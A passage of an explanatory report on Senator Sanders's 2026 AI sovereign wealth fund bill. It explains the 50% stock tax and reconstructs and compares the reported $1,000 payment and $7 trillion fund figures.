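# Dividend payments to Americans under the Sanders AI wealth fund bill

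## What the bill proposes

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on June 18, 2026. The bill would require large artificial intelligence companies to give half of their stock to the federal government. A public fund would hold the shares, and each year Congress could spend an amount equal to roughly 5% of the fund's value, partly on payments to individuals. Sanders's office has put the first payments at more than $1,000 a person, but that figure is not in the bill.

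A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund that a government owns. Its basic function, according to Schena (2026) in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, is to hold and invest government savings for citizens' present and future needs, under laws that set how money comes in and when it may go out. Norway built its fund, now worth more than $2 trillion, from oil money. Alaska's $91 billion Permanent Fund has collected the state's surplus oil revenue since 1976 and paid residents yearly since 1982.

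Those governments saved money they already had and invested it. Sanders's fund would start with shares in a single industry, and the government would pay nothing for them. "We're not buying it. We're getting it," Sanders told reporters. *Make AI work for ordinary people* (Munis, 2026) recorded the remark on the day the bill was introduced.

### The stock tax

The government would get the shares through a tax that companies pay in stock instead of cash. The tax would apply to any "applicable AI company", which the bill defines as a firm with more than $200 million in annual revenue from AI data centers, the chips and computers used in them, the development or sale of large AI models, or advanced robotics. Each such company would have to issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held 50% of the company's shares.

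*An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis from the American Action Forum, a center-right policy institute, gives the example of a company with 100 shares. Because the tax must be paid in newly issued shares, the company has to issue 100 new shares to the Treasury rather than transfer 50 existing ones. The Treasury then holds half of the 200 shares, and the original owners' stake falls from 100% to 50%. An investor with ten shares keeps all ten, but they now represent 5% of the company instead of 10%.

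This fall in percentage is called dilution. In an ordinary share issue, the existing owners get something in return because buyers pay the company cash for the new shares. Under the bill, the company would receive no cash. If its total market value stayed the same, each old share would be worth half as much.

The bill would require further transfers of stock after the first and largest one, although Sanders's office describes the tax as one-time. A company that later issued ten shares to its employees would owe the Treasury another ten, to keep the government's stake at half. Buying back shares would not reduce the amount due. The Treasury's shares would have to match the existing ones class by class, so where founders hold stock with extra votes, the Treasury would get half of that class too. A company's charter could not block the issuance of these shares, and the penalty for underpaying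 would be calculated on a 60% stake.

### The fund, the Commission and structural separation

The shares would go into the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund, a trust fund in the Treasury. A new seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would appoint the members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, with the Senate's consent. The Senate majority leader would supply the lists for four seats: the chair, a labor representative, someone with AI experience, and a representative of public safety or national security. The Speaker of the House would supply the lists for the other three: the vice-chair, an experienced manager of large public or institutional funds, and a privacy specialist.

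No more than four members could belong to the same party. They would serve five-year terms, could not own a stake in an applicable AI company, and could not have worked for one in the two years before their appointment. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The office's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* reserves one seat for expertise in AI safety, but the U.S. Senate text defines the requirement more broadly as experience in developing, deploying or governing AI systems, which many people with no background in safety could meet.

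The Commission would use its votes to put as many directors on each company's board as the fund's stake allowed. Its goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and its directors could pursue them even if this reduced the company's profits. The American Action Forum objects that directors who share an agenda would tend to steer rival firms in the same direction, despite the bill's ban on coordinating competitors. The Commission's goals include no duty to earn the highest return, which matters more to anyone hoping for a payment. Congress, not the Commission, would still decide who gets money from the fund.

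The bill would require some companies to break up before paying the stock tax. Under its structural separation requirement, an applicable AI company could not run any other kind of business. A retailer that also operated AI data centers, for instance, would have 90 days from the bill's enactment to split in two. The two companies could not share officers or directors, own stock in each other, lend to each other or run joint ventures. The tax would then apply only to the AI company.

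### Three meanings of "dividend"

News reports and Sanders's documents use "dividend" for three different flows of money, and much of the confusion about the bill comes from treating them as one.

A shareholder dividend is cash that a company pays to all its shareholders, with the same amount for each share. With half the shares, the fund would collect half of any such dividend. Sanders expects the money for payments to Americans to come from these dividends, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), although he acknowledged to reporters that many AI firms were not profitable.

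The second flow, the 5% draw, is the amount the bill authorizes Congress to take from the fund each year. It equals 5% of the fund's average market value, minus the cost of running the fund. An authorization permits Congress to provide money for a purpose, but Congress must pass an appropriation to actually provide it. The office's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* summary calls the draw "an annual dividend of 5%", but its size depends on the price of the stock, not on what the companies earn or pay out.

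The bill also proposes direct payments to individuals. Roll Call reported Sanders's estimate that the initial "dividends" would be about $1,000 per person. Alaska uses the same term for its yearly payment to residents.

The fund's dividend income, its 5% draw and the direct payments to Americans could be very different amounts. As a hypothetical example, suppose the fund held $100 billion in stock and the companies paid dividends equal to 1% of their value that year. The fund would receive $1 billion in dividends, while the 5% draw would be $5 billion before running costs. Congress would choose how much of the draw to send to individuals, which might be all of it or none.

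Munis wrote that the checks would come "from the expected 5% dividend from the AI companies", which describes the draw from the fund as a shareholder dividend. The bill does not require any company to pay out 5% of its value, or to pay a dividend at all.

### Sanders's case for public ownership

Sanders argues that the public should share in the wealth from AI because companies train their models on huge quantities of people's books, songs, journalism, computer code and social media posts. In *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a speech on the Senate floor, Sanders (2026) called this material "our collective human intelligence" and accused the companies of taking it without permission or compensation. He quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that AI models learned from humanity's collective experience and knowledge. On this view, AI is a public resource, much as oil is in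 Norway or Alaska.

Sanders's second reason is that shares carry votes, which is why he wants stock instead of a tax on profits. He expects AI to threaten jobs, privacy and children's mental health, and he wants the public to be able to stop harmful developments. In an Associated Press interview that Newsday carried, he contrasted his plan with the softer ideas of Altman and President Trump, who he suggested might hand over 5% of profits to "buy off the public".

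The collective-knowledge argument is a stronger case for owing the public something than for owing it a particular amount. Engineers' work, chips and investors' money also went into these systems, and the argument gives no reason to choose a half share over a tenth or a quarter. The tax would also apply to makers of chips and robots, some of which have not trained a model on anyone's writing. And if the resource is the knowledge of all humanity, it isn't obvious why only Americans should receive the payments. In the critical newsletter essay *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) attacks the comparison with oil, arguing that Silicon Valley companies are very different from the industries that finance most sovereign wealth funds.

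Still, the broad idea has support. In a June 2026 survey that Schena cites, about seven in ten Americans agreed that the government should require AI companies to transfer half of their stock to such a fund. Trump has spoken favorably of public stakes in AI firms, and OpenAI has proposed a "public wealth fund." The bill's findings list OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk as supporters of an AI sovereign wealth fund, but this overstates their agreement with Sanders. Munis reported that OpenAI's Altman told Sanders he could not support a 50% stake, and the Musk proposal quoted in the findings is for federal checks and does not mention a fund.

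### History and status

Sanders announced the plan on June 1, 2026, in a Senate speech and a New York Times op-ed, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. He promised direct payments in both but did not say how much they would be. In the speech, he listed Alaska's recent checks, which ranged from over $3,000 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. In the op-ed, he left the spending priorities and mechanics to the coming legislation.

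On June 18, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders estimated the fund's value in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* and wrote that a 5% dividend "could provide" a direct payment of more than $1,000 to everyone in America. The bill itself includes the 5% rule but does not specify a payment amount.

The Senate numbered the bill S. 4825 and referred it the same day to the Committee on Finance, which handles taxes. Sanders had no cosponsors at the time. In mid-August, the legislative tracker BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) page still listed him as the only sponsor and the June referral as the last action. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of a House companion bill, a hearing, or a plan to bring the measure back.

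The bill will lapse if it has not become law when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the swearing-in date for the new Congress given in ABC News' *House Democrats will start their majority focused on boosting healthcare* (2026). Sanders would then have to reintroduce it under a new number.

Sanders's prospects of passing the bill will be somewhat better than in June, when Roll Call judged it unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress, because Democrats will control both chambers. Sanders will chair the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, where he intends to take a "hard look" at AI and robotics, as News From The States reported in *US Sen. Bernie Sanders vows to revive 'Medicare for All' debate* (2026). But he could not use that position to advance this bill, because tax bills go to the Finance Committee. Trump would also have to sign it, unless two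 thirds of each chamber voted to override a veto.

S. 4825 is easy to confuse with a later Sanders bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that in September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled legislation that would ban artificial superintelligence, pause the most advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, wrote that Sanders would try again in January with a Senate majority behind him, referring to that pause and ban rather than the wealth fund.

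Even if Congress passed the wealth fund bill unchanged, the bill alone would not entitle anyone to a payment. The stock would first have to be valued, because the 5% draw is based on its value. Congress would then have to vote to release the money and decide how much should go to individuals, since the bill also allows spending on health care, education, housing and the environment. The fund would need enough cash to pay the amount approved, and the bill would not require it to sell shares to raise that cash. Finally, lawmakers would have to decide who is eligible, because the bill describes the recipients only as "the American people".

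## How the $1,000 figure was reached and why reports differed

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders did not show its working for the $1,000 figure. Its June 18 press release does contain two of the three numbers needed to reconstruct it: a fund worth an estimated $7 trillion and a yearly draw of 5%. The third number is the country's population. The latest official estimate, in the U.S. Census Bureau's *The Fourth of July* (2026), is 341,784,857 people on July 1, 2025. The sum is then:

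- $7 trillion × 5% = $350 billion a year
- $350 billion ÷ 341.8 million people = about $1,024 a person a year

Rounding the population to 342 million gives a payment of $1,023 per person. Dividing up the whole fund first gives about the same result. Each person's share of the $7 trillion would be about $20,480 in stock, and 5% of that is $1,024.

The office's claim that the draw "could provide" more than $1,000 a person is therefore correct, though the amount exceeds $1,000 by only $24. The word "could" is also accurate, because Congress would not have to spend the money on payments.

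### Where $1,045 came from

The Center Square, a news service, published a more exact figure of about $1,045 per person. It said it divided 5% of $7 trillion, or $350 billion, by the current US population. But a payment of $1,045 corresponds to a population of about 335 million, roughly 7 million fewer than the latest estimate.

The Center Square most likely used an old population count. The U.S. Census Bureau's December 2023 estimate of 334,914,895 people gives $1,045 to the nearest dollar, which is close to The Center Square's figure. This is an inference, because The Center Square did not name its source for the population.

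That estimate is now out of date because the country has grown since 2023 and the Bureau has revised its 2023 figure. Each annual release replaces the whole series back to the last census, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026). The growth figures in that release imply a 2023 population of about 336.8 million. With the current estimate, The Center Square's method would have given $1,024.

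A more recent count would lower the payment slightly further, to $1,020 each. The U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census* puts the population at about 343 million in July 2026. At the latest yearly growth of 1.8 million, the population would reach 350 million in about 2030, and the payment would then fall to $1,000.

### What a $1,000 payment depends on

The population makes little difference to the result. The other inputs matter more, and a general formula shows how:

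payment per person = (5% × V − C) × s ÷ N

Here V is the fund's average market value over the year, C is the cost of running the fund, s is the share of the draw that Congress spends on direct payments, and N is the number of people who receive one. The $1,024 figure assumes that V is the full $7 trillion, C is zero, s is 100%, and N is the entire population. The first three assumptions raise the payment, and the last one lowers it.

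These choices leave little room for error. Paying exactly $1,000 to each of 341.8 million people would cost $341.8 billion, leaving $8.2 billion of the $350 billion draw.

Each $1 trillion in the fund supports a payment of about $146 a person, so the payment would drop below $1,000 if the fund were worth less than about $6.84 trillion. *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (Cappelletti, 2026), an Associated Press story that Newsday carried, gave Sanders's estimate of the fund's value as "nearly $7 trillion". The payment would be $1,009 if that meant $6.9 trillion and $995 if it meant $6.8 trillion.

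A large fall in AI stocks would change the payment far more than rounding. If the shares lost half their value and stayed there for the year, the payment would be $512. Sanders told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Newsday, that "we're not going to lose any money" even if an AI bubble burst. He is right in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for the shares, but people expecting $1,000 would receive less.

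The cost of running the fund is the safest item to leave out of the calculation. Every $1 billion in annual costs would reduce each payment by about $3. Costs would have to exceed $8.2 billion a year, about 0.12% of the fund's value, to bring the payment below $1,000. The seven-member commission would mostly hold shares and vote them, so it would probably spend much less, even with a large staff.

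Spending on public services, which the U.S. Senate text also allows, is a bigger threat to the $1,000 payment. With a $7 trillion fund, Congress could spend only about 2.3% of the draw on services before the payment fell below $1,000. An even split between payments and services would leave $512 a person.

This makes part of the early coverage misleading. Cappelletti wrote that the fund would generate hundreds of billions of dollars a year for direct payments and for programs such as health care. The total is right, but payments of $1,000 would use up nearly all of it. Sanders's office was more careful about the order, writing in its press release that the payments would come "to start" and the services "eventually", if the companies keep growing quickly.

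The number of recipients is the only input that could raise the payment. If a later law left out 10 million people, everyone else would get about $31 more. Adding the 3.2 million residents of Puerto Rico, whom the Census Bureau counts separately from the national total, would lower each payment by nearly $10.

### How news outlets reported the figure

Most outlets started from the same estimate and reported roughly the same payment. Roll Call reported "about $1,000" a year, and Munis described yearly $1,000 checks in Fortune. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders’ New AI Bill Would Pay Americans $1,000 a Year* gave the same figure. "More than $1,000", "about $1,000" and "$1,000" differ only by rounding.

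Some reports gave the size of the fund, $7 trillion, more prominence than the payment. The two figures are consistent because $7 trillion is the estimated value of all the stock, while the payment is one person's share of a single year's draw.

How often the payment would come caused more confusion, partly because of the press release. The office called the 5% dividend "annual" but then referred to "a direct payment" without saying how often it would be made, so readers had to infer that it would be yearly too. The bill supports that reading, because it authorizes the 5% draw for each fiscal year. So does the office's bill summary, which cites Alaska's annual payment of $1,000 as a precedent. But someone who heard only the introduction to NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, which mentioned "a $1,000 check" for every American, could easily have thought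 the payment would be made only once.

Several outlets also dropped the office's "could". The Center Square kept it, but Newsday's Associated Press story said that the draw "would provide" payments of more than $1,000, and Gizmodo wrote that taxpayers "would receive" $1,000 a year. This error is more serious than the gap between $1,024 and $1,045 because it presents an illustration of what the fund might afford as a benefit that the bill would create.

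Two writers described the payments as "thousands". *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026), an article on the technology site Android Authority, used the word in its headline but gave the amount as $1,000 a year in the line below. The headline would be true of several years' payments added together. For a single year's payment to reach $2,000, the fund would have to be worth about $13.7 trillion. Sanders told reporters that the amount "will probably go up as AI becomes more prosperous", according to Gizmodo, but under the 5% rule the payment could double only if the fund's value per person doubled or Congress added money from elsewhere.

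The New York Post column *Socialists want to turn AI into a $7B slush fund* (Moynihan, 2026) described a $7 billion fund and "thousands of dollars" for every American. It understated the fund's size by a factor of a thousand. A 5% draw on $7 billion would pay each person about $1, and distributing the entire fund would pay each person about $20.

The largest discrepancy was in the headline of *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason. But the article itself describes direct payments "each fiscal year" from a 5% draw and cites the same $7 trillion estimate as the other reports. Neither the bill nor the press release contains a monthly figure, and the article offers no separate estimate to support one, so the headline appears to give the wrong period. The June 19 version of the article carried no correction. Reason also wrote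 that the plan could mean "as much as" $1,000 for everyone, which turns the office's "more than $1,000" into a maximum.

| Source | Figure | Period | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders | More than $1,000 | Year, by implication | Payment per person that the draw could support |
| Newsday (Associated Press) | More than $1,000 | Year | Payment to every American |
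| Roll Call | About $1,000 | Year | Sanders's estimate of the initial payment per person |
| The Center Square | About $1,045 | Year | Whole draw divided by the population |
| Munis (Fortune) | $1,000 | Year | Check to every American |
| Gizmodo | $1,000 | Year | Payment to taxpayers |
| McNeal (Android Authority) | "Thousands" in the headline, $1,000 below it | Year | Payment to everyone in the US |
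| NPR, introduction | $1,000 | Not stated | Check to every American |
| Moynihan (New York Post) | "Thousands of dollars" | Not stated | Payment to every American |
| Reason, headline | $1,000 | Month | Payment to everyone |
| Reason, article | As much as $1,000 | Fiscal year | Payment to everyone |

### Could the fund pay $1,000 a month?

A fund of the size Sanders estimates could not pay $1,000 a month for long. Paying that amount to each of 341.8 million people would cost about $4.1 trillion a year, which is 59% of a $7 trillion fund and almost twelve times the draw that the bill authorizes. To cover the cost with a 5% draw, the fund would have to be worth about $82 trillion.

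Each person's share of the fund is about $20,480. If Congress dropped the 5% limit and required the fund to sell its stock to make the payments, the money would run out after 20 monthly payments, assuming share prices held steady. In practice it would probably run out sooner, because selling trillions of dollars of stock in one industry would push the price down. If Congress kept the 5% draw and spread it over the year, each person would get about $85 a month.

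## Where the $7 trillion estimate comes from

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders based its $7 trillion estimate on "current valuations" in June 2026. The fund would own half of each company, so the estimate implies that the companies paying the tax were together worth about $14 trillion. The office's press release and bill summary do not list the companies, give a date for the share prices or explain the method, and no list has appeared elsewhere.

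The $14 trillion of AI businesses behind the office's estimate would equal more than a quarter of the US stock market, although some of those businesses were not listed in June. The law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz write in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that taking 2% of the stock of every company listed in the US would raise a trillion dollars, which implies a market worth about $50 trillion. They support the bill, and Sanders based his plan on a stock tax they devised.

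In his own documents, Sanders only hints at which companies he had in mind. In his June op-ed, he named OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI as targets of the tax. The press release also mentions Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta. His office's bill summary calls the eight richest Americans "AI oligarchs", which suggests a longer list than three AI labs.

### Which companies the bill covers

The bill taxes any corporation or partnership that engages in "activities related to" at least one of four kinds of AI business and has more than $200 million in gross receipts from those activities in a calendar year. It does not list the companies that qualify.

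| Category | What counts | Companies it would probably bring in |
|---|---|---|
| AI data centers | Sites that develop or run AI models at scale, or sites above 20 megawatts with high-power server racks or liquid cooling | Amazon, Microsoft and other cloud companies; owners of large data centers |
| AI computing infrastructure | Chips, computers, networking equipment and storage for AI data centers or for training and running AI models at scale | Nvidia, Dell |
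| AI services | Developing, distributing or selling an AI model trained with at least 10^25 computing operations | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta |
| Advanced robotics | Researching or making machines that use AI to work with some independence from human control, for commercial or industrial purposes | Waymo, Tesla |

Gross receipts are a company's sales before it subtracts expenses, so an AI lab that loses money can still owe the tax. The U.S. Senate text counts only receipts from the four AI categories, so a supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales and a $100 million robotics business would stay below the threshold. Reason wrote instead that the measure includes money from all sources, which widens the pool of taxable companies.

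A company could not avoid the tax by splitting into smaller ones, because the bill adds together the AI receipts of businesses under common control. For the same reason, the tax could apply to Waymo, the self-driving car company that Reason lists among the bill's targets, even if its own sales were below $200 million, because Waymo belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet.

Some of the definitions are broader than their names suggest. A data center can qualify based on its power and cooling alone, even if it runs no AI, so a large, liquid-cooled cryptocurrency mine might count. The AI services category covers distributing a model as well as building one, so it would include cloud companies that resell other firms' models. The Treasury would adjust the 10^25 threshold each year as training methods improve.

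Whether the bill covers a chip or computer depends on how the buyer uses it. A graphics chip would count in an AI data center but not in a home computer. To help the Treasury trace these sales, the bill would require large business customers to report their AI suppliers and how much they paid them. The reporting threshold would be $25 million in purchases, according to the office's summary. The government could use these reports to identify which companies owed the tax, but only after the bill became law.

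It is also unclear how many foreign companies, if any, the office counted. The definition of an applicable AI company does not mention nationality, although the press release refers to the largest AI companies "in our country". The bill has separate rules to stop American companies from avoiding the tax by moving abroad. In *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Leddy treats those rules as part of an effort to tax domestic AI activity. If foreign chipmakers with large sales to American data centers also owed the tax, the fund could be worth much more.

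The $200 million threshold probably has little effect on the total. Even a hundred companies near the threshold, worth $10 billion each, would together be worth only $1 trillion. Most of the $14 trillion must come from a few very large companies.

### Could the figure come from the AI labs alone?

Gizmodo reported that the $7 trillion estimate came from the current valuation of the country's top AI labs, but the labs were worth far too little for this to be right.

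Investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. OpenAI was planning to go public at a valuation of about $1 trillion, according to Bearer-Friend and Polcz. The third lab, xAI, had no separate market value because it had merged with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, as American Bazaar reported. The most generous approach is therefore to count all of SpaceX, including its rockets and satellites.

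For the three companies to reach $14 trillion, SpaceX would have had to be worth about $12 trillion, which is not plausible. The office's summary calls Musk the owner of SpaceX and Tesla and the world's first trillionaire, and *Gizmodo* reported that his fortune had passed $1 trillion the same week. If SpaceX had been worth $12 trillion, his entire fortune would have equaled only about a twelfth of the company's value.

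If SpaceX is worth $2 trillion, a round number assumed here, the three companies are together worth just under $4 trillion. Half of that is about $2 trillion, which would fund a yearly payment of $290 a person if Congress spent the whole 5% draw on payments. Even the full value of the three companies would be far below $7 trillion.

Gizmodo may have used "AI labs" loosely to include companies such as Google and Meta, which develop their own models. The statement could then be true, depending on how much of Google and Meta the office counted.

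### A narrow and a broad reconstruction

Adding chipmakers closes part of the gap, and adding the large technology companies more than closes it. The reconstruction below keeps the values for the three labs and adds rounded market values for listed companies from about the end of 2025. Those market values are roughly six months older than the office's estimate, so the totals show the approximate scale of each version, not its exact value in June.

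The narrow version adds Nvidia ($4.5 trillion) and Broadcom, another large designer of AI chips ($1.6 trillion). The broad version also includes the whole of Alphabet ($3.8 trillion), Microsoft ($3.6 trillion), Amazon ($2.5 trillion) and Meta ($1.7 trillion). The payments, like the office's $1,000 figure, are based on everyone getting an equal share of the full draw.

| Version | Combined value | Half stake | Yearly payment per person |
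|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs, with all of SpaceX | $4.0 trillion | $2.0 trillion | $290 |
| Narrow: labs and two chipmakers | $10.1 trillion | $5.0 trillion | $736 |
| Office's estimate | $14 trillion | $7 trillion | $1,024 |
| Broad: all of the above companies, plus Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta | $21.7 trillion | $10.8 trillion | $1,585 |

The office's estimate falls between the two versions. It would match the narrow version plus about a third of the value of Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Counting only part of their value is a reasonable reading of the bill, because only the AI parts of those companies would owe the tax.

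But a very different list gives almost the same total. Nvidia, Alphabet, Meta and the three labs, all counted in full, come to just under $14 trillion without Broadcom, Microsoft or Amazon. We therefore can't tell from the total which companies the office used, but $7 trillion is a plausible size for the fund, provided that the tax covers much more than the labs.

The table omits Dell, Tesla, some chipmakers and the owners of specialized data centers, and including them could raise the total. Counting only SpaceX's AI business would lower it. Each $1 trillion change in combined value changes the yearly payment by about $73.

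This dependence on suppliers would help the fund if the profits from AI went to them instead of to AI labs. Windfall Trust's newsletter *How Trump and Sanders would take AI stocks*, written before the bill's text appeared, warned that a tax on AI labs would raise little in that case. The published bill includes many of those suppliers, but it would still miss profits that went to ordinary businesses using AI and benefits that reached consumers through lower prices.

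### Pricing the AI part of a mixed company

Counting the whole value of the large technology companies, rather than a third of it, raises the annual dividend by more than $550 a person. Share prices do not show how much of that value comes from AI, because a single Alphabet share, for example, covers advertising, YouTube, cloud computing, AI models and Waymo.

Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* said the government would get half of "everything from Amazon to Nvidia to Microsoft to SpaceX", but also that it would take equity only in the AI businesses. The article compared separating those businesses from the rest of each company to dividing online from offline business in 1998, a distinction that soon blurred. Sanders had conceded in his op-ed that a government stake in a company only partly in AI would be "complicated".

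If a search company puts an AI-written answer above its search results and sells advertising beside both, some of that revenue comes from AI, but the company's accounts may not show how much. Microsoft has a similar problem with office software that includes an AI assistant. The bill has no formula for dividing such revenue, either for the $200 million test or for the breakup that follows.

A cloud company may run ordinary websites and AI models in the same data center. If the site uses more than 20 megawatts and has liquid cooling, the bill treats all of it as an AI data center. Much of Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud business could therefore count as AI business.

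But an AI business could be worth less on its own than as part of its parent company. Google's AI work benefits from the company's advertising profits, its data and its billions of users. A separate AI company would have to buy those advantages or do without them. The estimate would be too high if the office included those benefits in the AI business's value and the breakup then removed them.

The yearly payment would rise by about $85 for every 10 percentage points of Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta counted as AI business. If that share were 20% instead of a third, the payment would be roughly $900.

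### Double counting

AI companies also own parts of one another, so adding up their market values counts those holdings more than once. For example, Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganized in October 2025. If OpenAI is worth $1 trillion, that stake adds $270 billion to Microsoft's value, and adding the full values of both companies counts that amount twice.

The effect on the fund is smaller because the fund would own shares in both companies and so benefit from part of the overlap. OpenAI would double its share count to pay the stock tax, cutting Microsoft's stake from 27% to 13.5%, or $135 billion. If Microsoft's AI business kept that stake and then gave half of its own shares to the fund, the fund's share of the holding would be worth $67.5 billion, compared with $135 billion in an estimate based on the old share prices. The difference is about $10 a person a year.

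The bill's ownership restrictions would bar a company with non-AI businesses, such as Microsoft, from owning shares in an applicable AI company. If Microsoft gave its OpenAI stake to its own shareholders before the tax took effect, the fund would get nothing from the stake through Microsoft, and the estimate would be too high by about $20 a person.

Alphabet and Amazon also own stakes in Anthropic, so the broad version in the table is somewhat too high. Counting a subsidiary separately from its parent, such as Waymo and Alphabet or xAI and SpaceX, could cause a larger error.

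These overlaps affect the payment less than the choice of how much of each large technology company to include. Accounting for several stakes the size of Microsoft's would lower the payment by only tens of dollars.

### How the Treasury would value the stock

The government would not need to value any company to collect the tax, because the number of new shares owed does not depend on their price. Share prices matter later, because the 5% draw depends on the fund's market value.

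Under the bill, shares in the fund with a "readily ascertainable market price" would be valued at that price. The Treasury Secretary would value all other shares using the latest transaction price, an appraisal or another reasonable method, and would have to update those values at least once a year.

The rule is simple to apply to Nvidia, whose shares are publicly traded, but it gives the Treasury much more discretion in valuing a private company. Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in June came from a private investment in which a small number of investors agreed on a price for some of the shares. The valuation applies that price to every share, but nobody had offered to buy the whole company for that amount.

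Private investors also often receive rights that ordinary shareholders do not, such as being paid first if the company is sold, so ordinary shares can be worth less than the price those investors paid. The bill would let the Secretary use an appraisal to correct for this, but does not require one or rank the permitted methods. Two reasonable methods could produce values hundreds of billions of dollars apart, so the Secretary's choice would raise or lower the money available for payments.

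The AI businesses of the large technology companies would be similarly hard to value at first. Google's AI business, for example, would have no share price of its own on the day of the breakup. The Windfall Trust noted that AI assets are hard to value when a company places them in a separate holding company without pressure from outside shareholders. The bill partly addresses this concern by barring the parent from keeping the new company's shares, so the parent would have to sell them or distribute them to its own shareholders. If the shares then traded on a stock exchange, they would soon have a market price.

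The 90-day deadline for these breakups would leave investors with little financial history to judge the new companies by, so early prices might be a poor guide to long-term value.

### Whether the bill would lower its own valuations

The $7 trillion estimate uses company valuations from June, when investors had little reason to expect that the companies would have to give up half their stock, because the bill had almost no chance of passing in Congress at the time. The magazine Reason objected that the bill would probably reduce the companies' value, leaving the fund with less than Sanders expects.

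Dilution alone does not prove this objection, because it would lower the price of each share without changing the company's total value. The company would still have the same chips, models, customers and cash. The fund would be worth less than the estimate only if the bill made the companies less profitable or harder to finance.

The rules for later share sales could do that. Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $1 each, half of them in the fund, and wants to raise $10 to build a data center that will be worth $10. Without the bill, it could sell ten new shares for $1 each, and the existing shares would keep their value.

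Under the bill, the company would have to give the Treasury a free share for every share it sold. Buyers would account for this, so the price would fall from $1 to 90 cents. The company would sell about 11 shares to raise its $10 and give about 11 more to the Treasury, leaving roughly 122 shares in a company worth $110. For the price to stay at $1, the data center would have to be worth $20, twice its cost.

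This would be a serious burden for AI labs that rely on selling shares to pay for computers and staff. They could borrow instead, but a company with large losses may struggle to borrow enough. The burden would be lighter for a profitable chipmaker that can pay for new projects from its earnings.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz's law review article *Sharing the Algorithm* (2025), which Sanders cited in his op-ed, accepts that a stock tax would reduce investment through dilution and could delay AI development by giving the public a role in company decisions. They consider these drawbacks small compared with the harms AI is already causing. That comparison is an argument for passing the tax, but the predicted drop in investment supports Reason's doubts about using current prices to estimate what the tax would yield.

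The fund's directors could also affect share prices, because the bill would let them put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit. Investors would probably pay less for a company whose largest shareholder had goals other than profit. The magazine Reason went further, arguing that a company run against its own financial interests could hardly stay profitable. That goes too far, because the bill permits such decisions without requiring the company to lose money, and some safety measures could prevent expensive accidents.

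Prices could also fall for two other reasons. The Windfall Trust warned that investors might sell in advance if they thought a government that had taken shares once would do so again. The structural separation rule could also reduce the number of possible buyers, because it bars any entity "engaged in any business other than" AI from holding an applicable AI company. Read literally, this might exclude banks, insurers and some investment funds, although the drafters may have meant only parent companies.

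The office's press release does not dispute that the companies could fall in value, but says that "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government." However, the fund would own half of each company, so it would bear half of any fall in that company's value, even though the government had paid nothing for the shares.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply more convincingly that a tax written into law would give companies more certainty than private deals with a president, which could change without warning. Investors might value that certainty. The tax would also take no cash from the companies when they first paid it, so it would not directly reduce what they could spend on research or equipment.

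That reply shows why the loss might be limited, but not why there would be no loss. Reason did not estimate the size of the fall, and the figure from Sanders's office does not account for one.

### The estimate in December 2026

Anthropic alone added about $600 billion to the value of a half stake in the AI industry between June and early December. It went public on November 19 at $83 a share and closed its first day up 17%, worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) put the shares about 45% above the offer price on December 4. At that price the company was worth about $2.17 trillion, more than twice its June valuation.

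The flotation would also have changed how the Treasury valued Anthropic's stock. In June, it would have had to rely on a private transaction or an appraisal, but in December it could have used the stock exchange price.

An index of chip stocks, by contrast, lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). A fall of that size would cancel Anthropic's gain if the chipmakers in the office's estimate had been worth about $4.8 trillion beforehand. Nvidia alone was worth nearly that much at the end of 2025.

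If Anthropic is counted at its December value and every other company is left unchanged, the narrow version would pay $824 a person and the broad version $1,673. If Nvidia and Broadcom were also a quarter below their end-of-2025 values, the payments would be $713 and $1,561. This second pair of figures is probably too low if chip shares rose earlier in 2026, because the autumn fall would then have started from a higher level.

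## How the yearly amount would be set

Chip stocks lost a quarter of their value in two months of 2026, so the payment depends heavily on when and how the government measures the fund. The rule for this is in section 9512(d), which the bill would add to the tax code. It sets the 5% draw in four steps:

1. Record the fund's market value on the last day of each month in the fiscal year, which runs from October 1 to September 30.
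2. Average those values, leaving out any month in which the fund held no assets.
3. Take 5% of the average.
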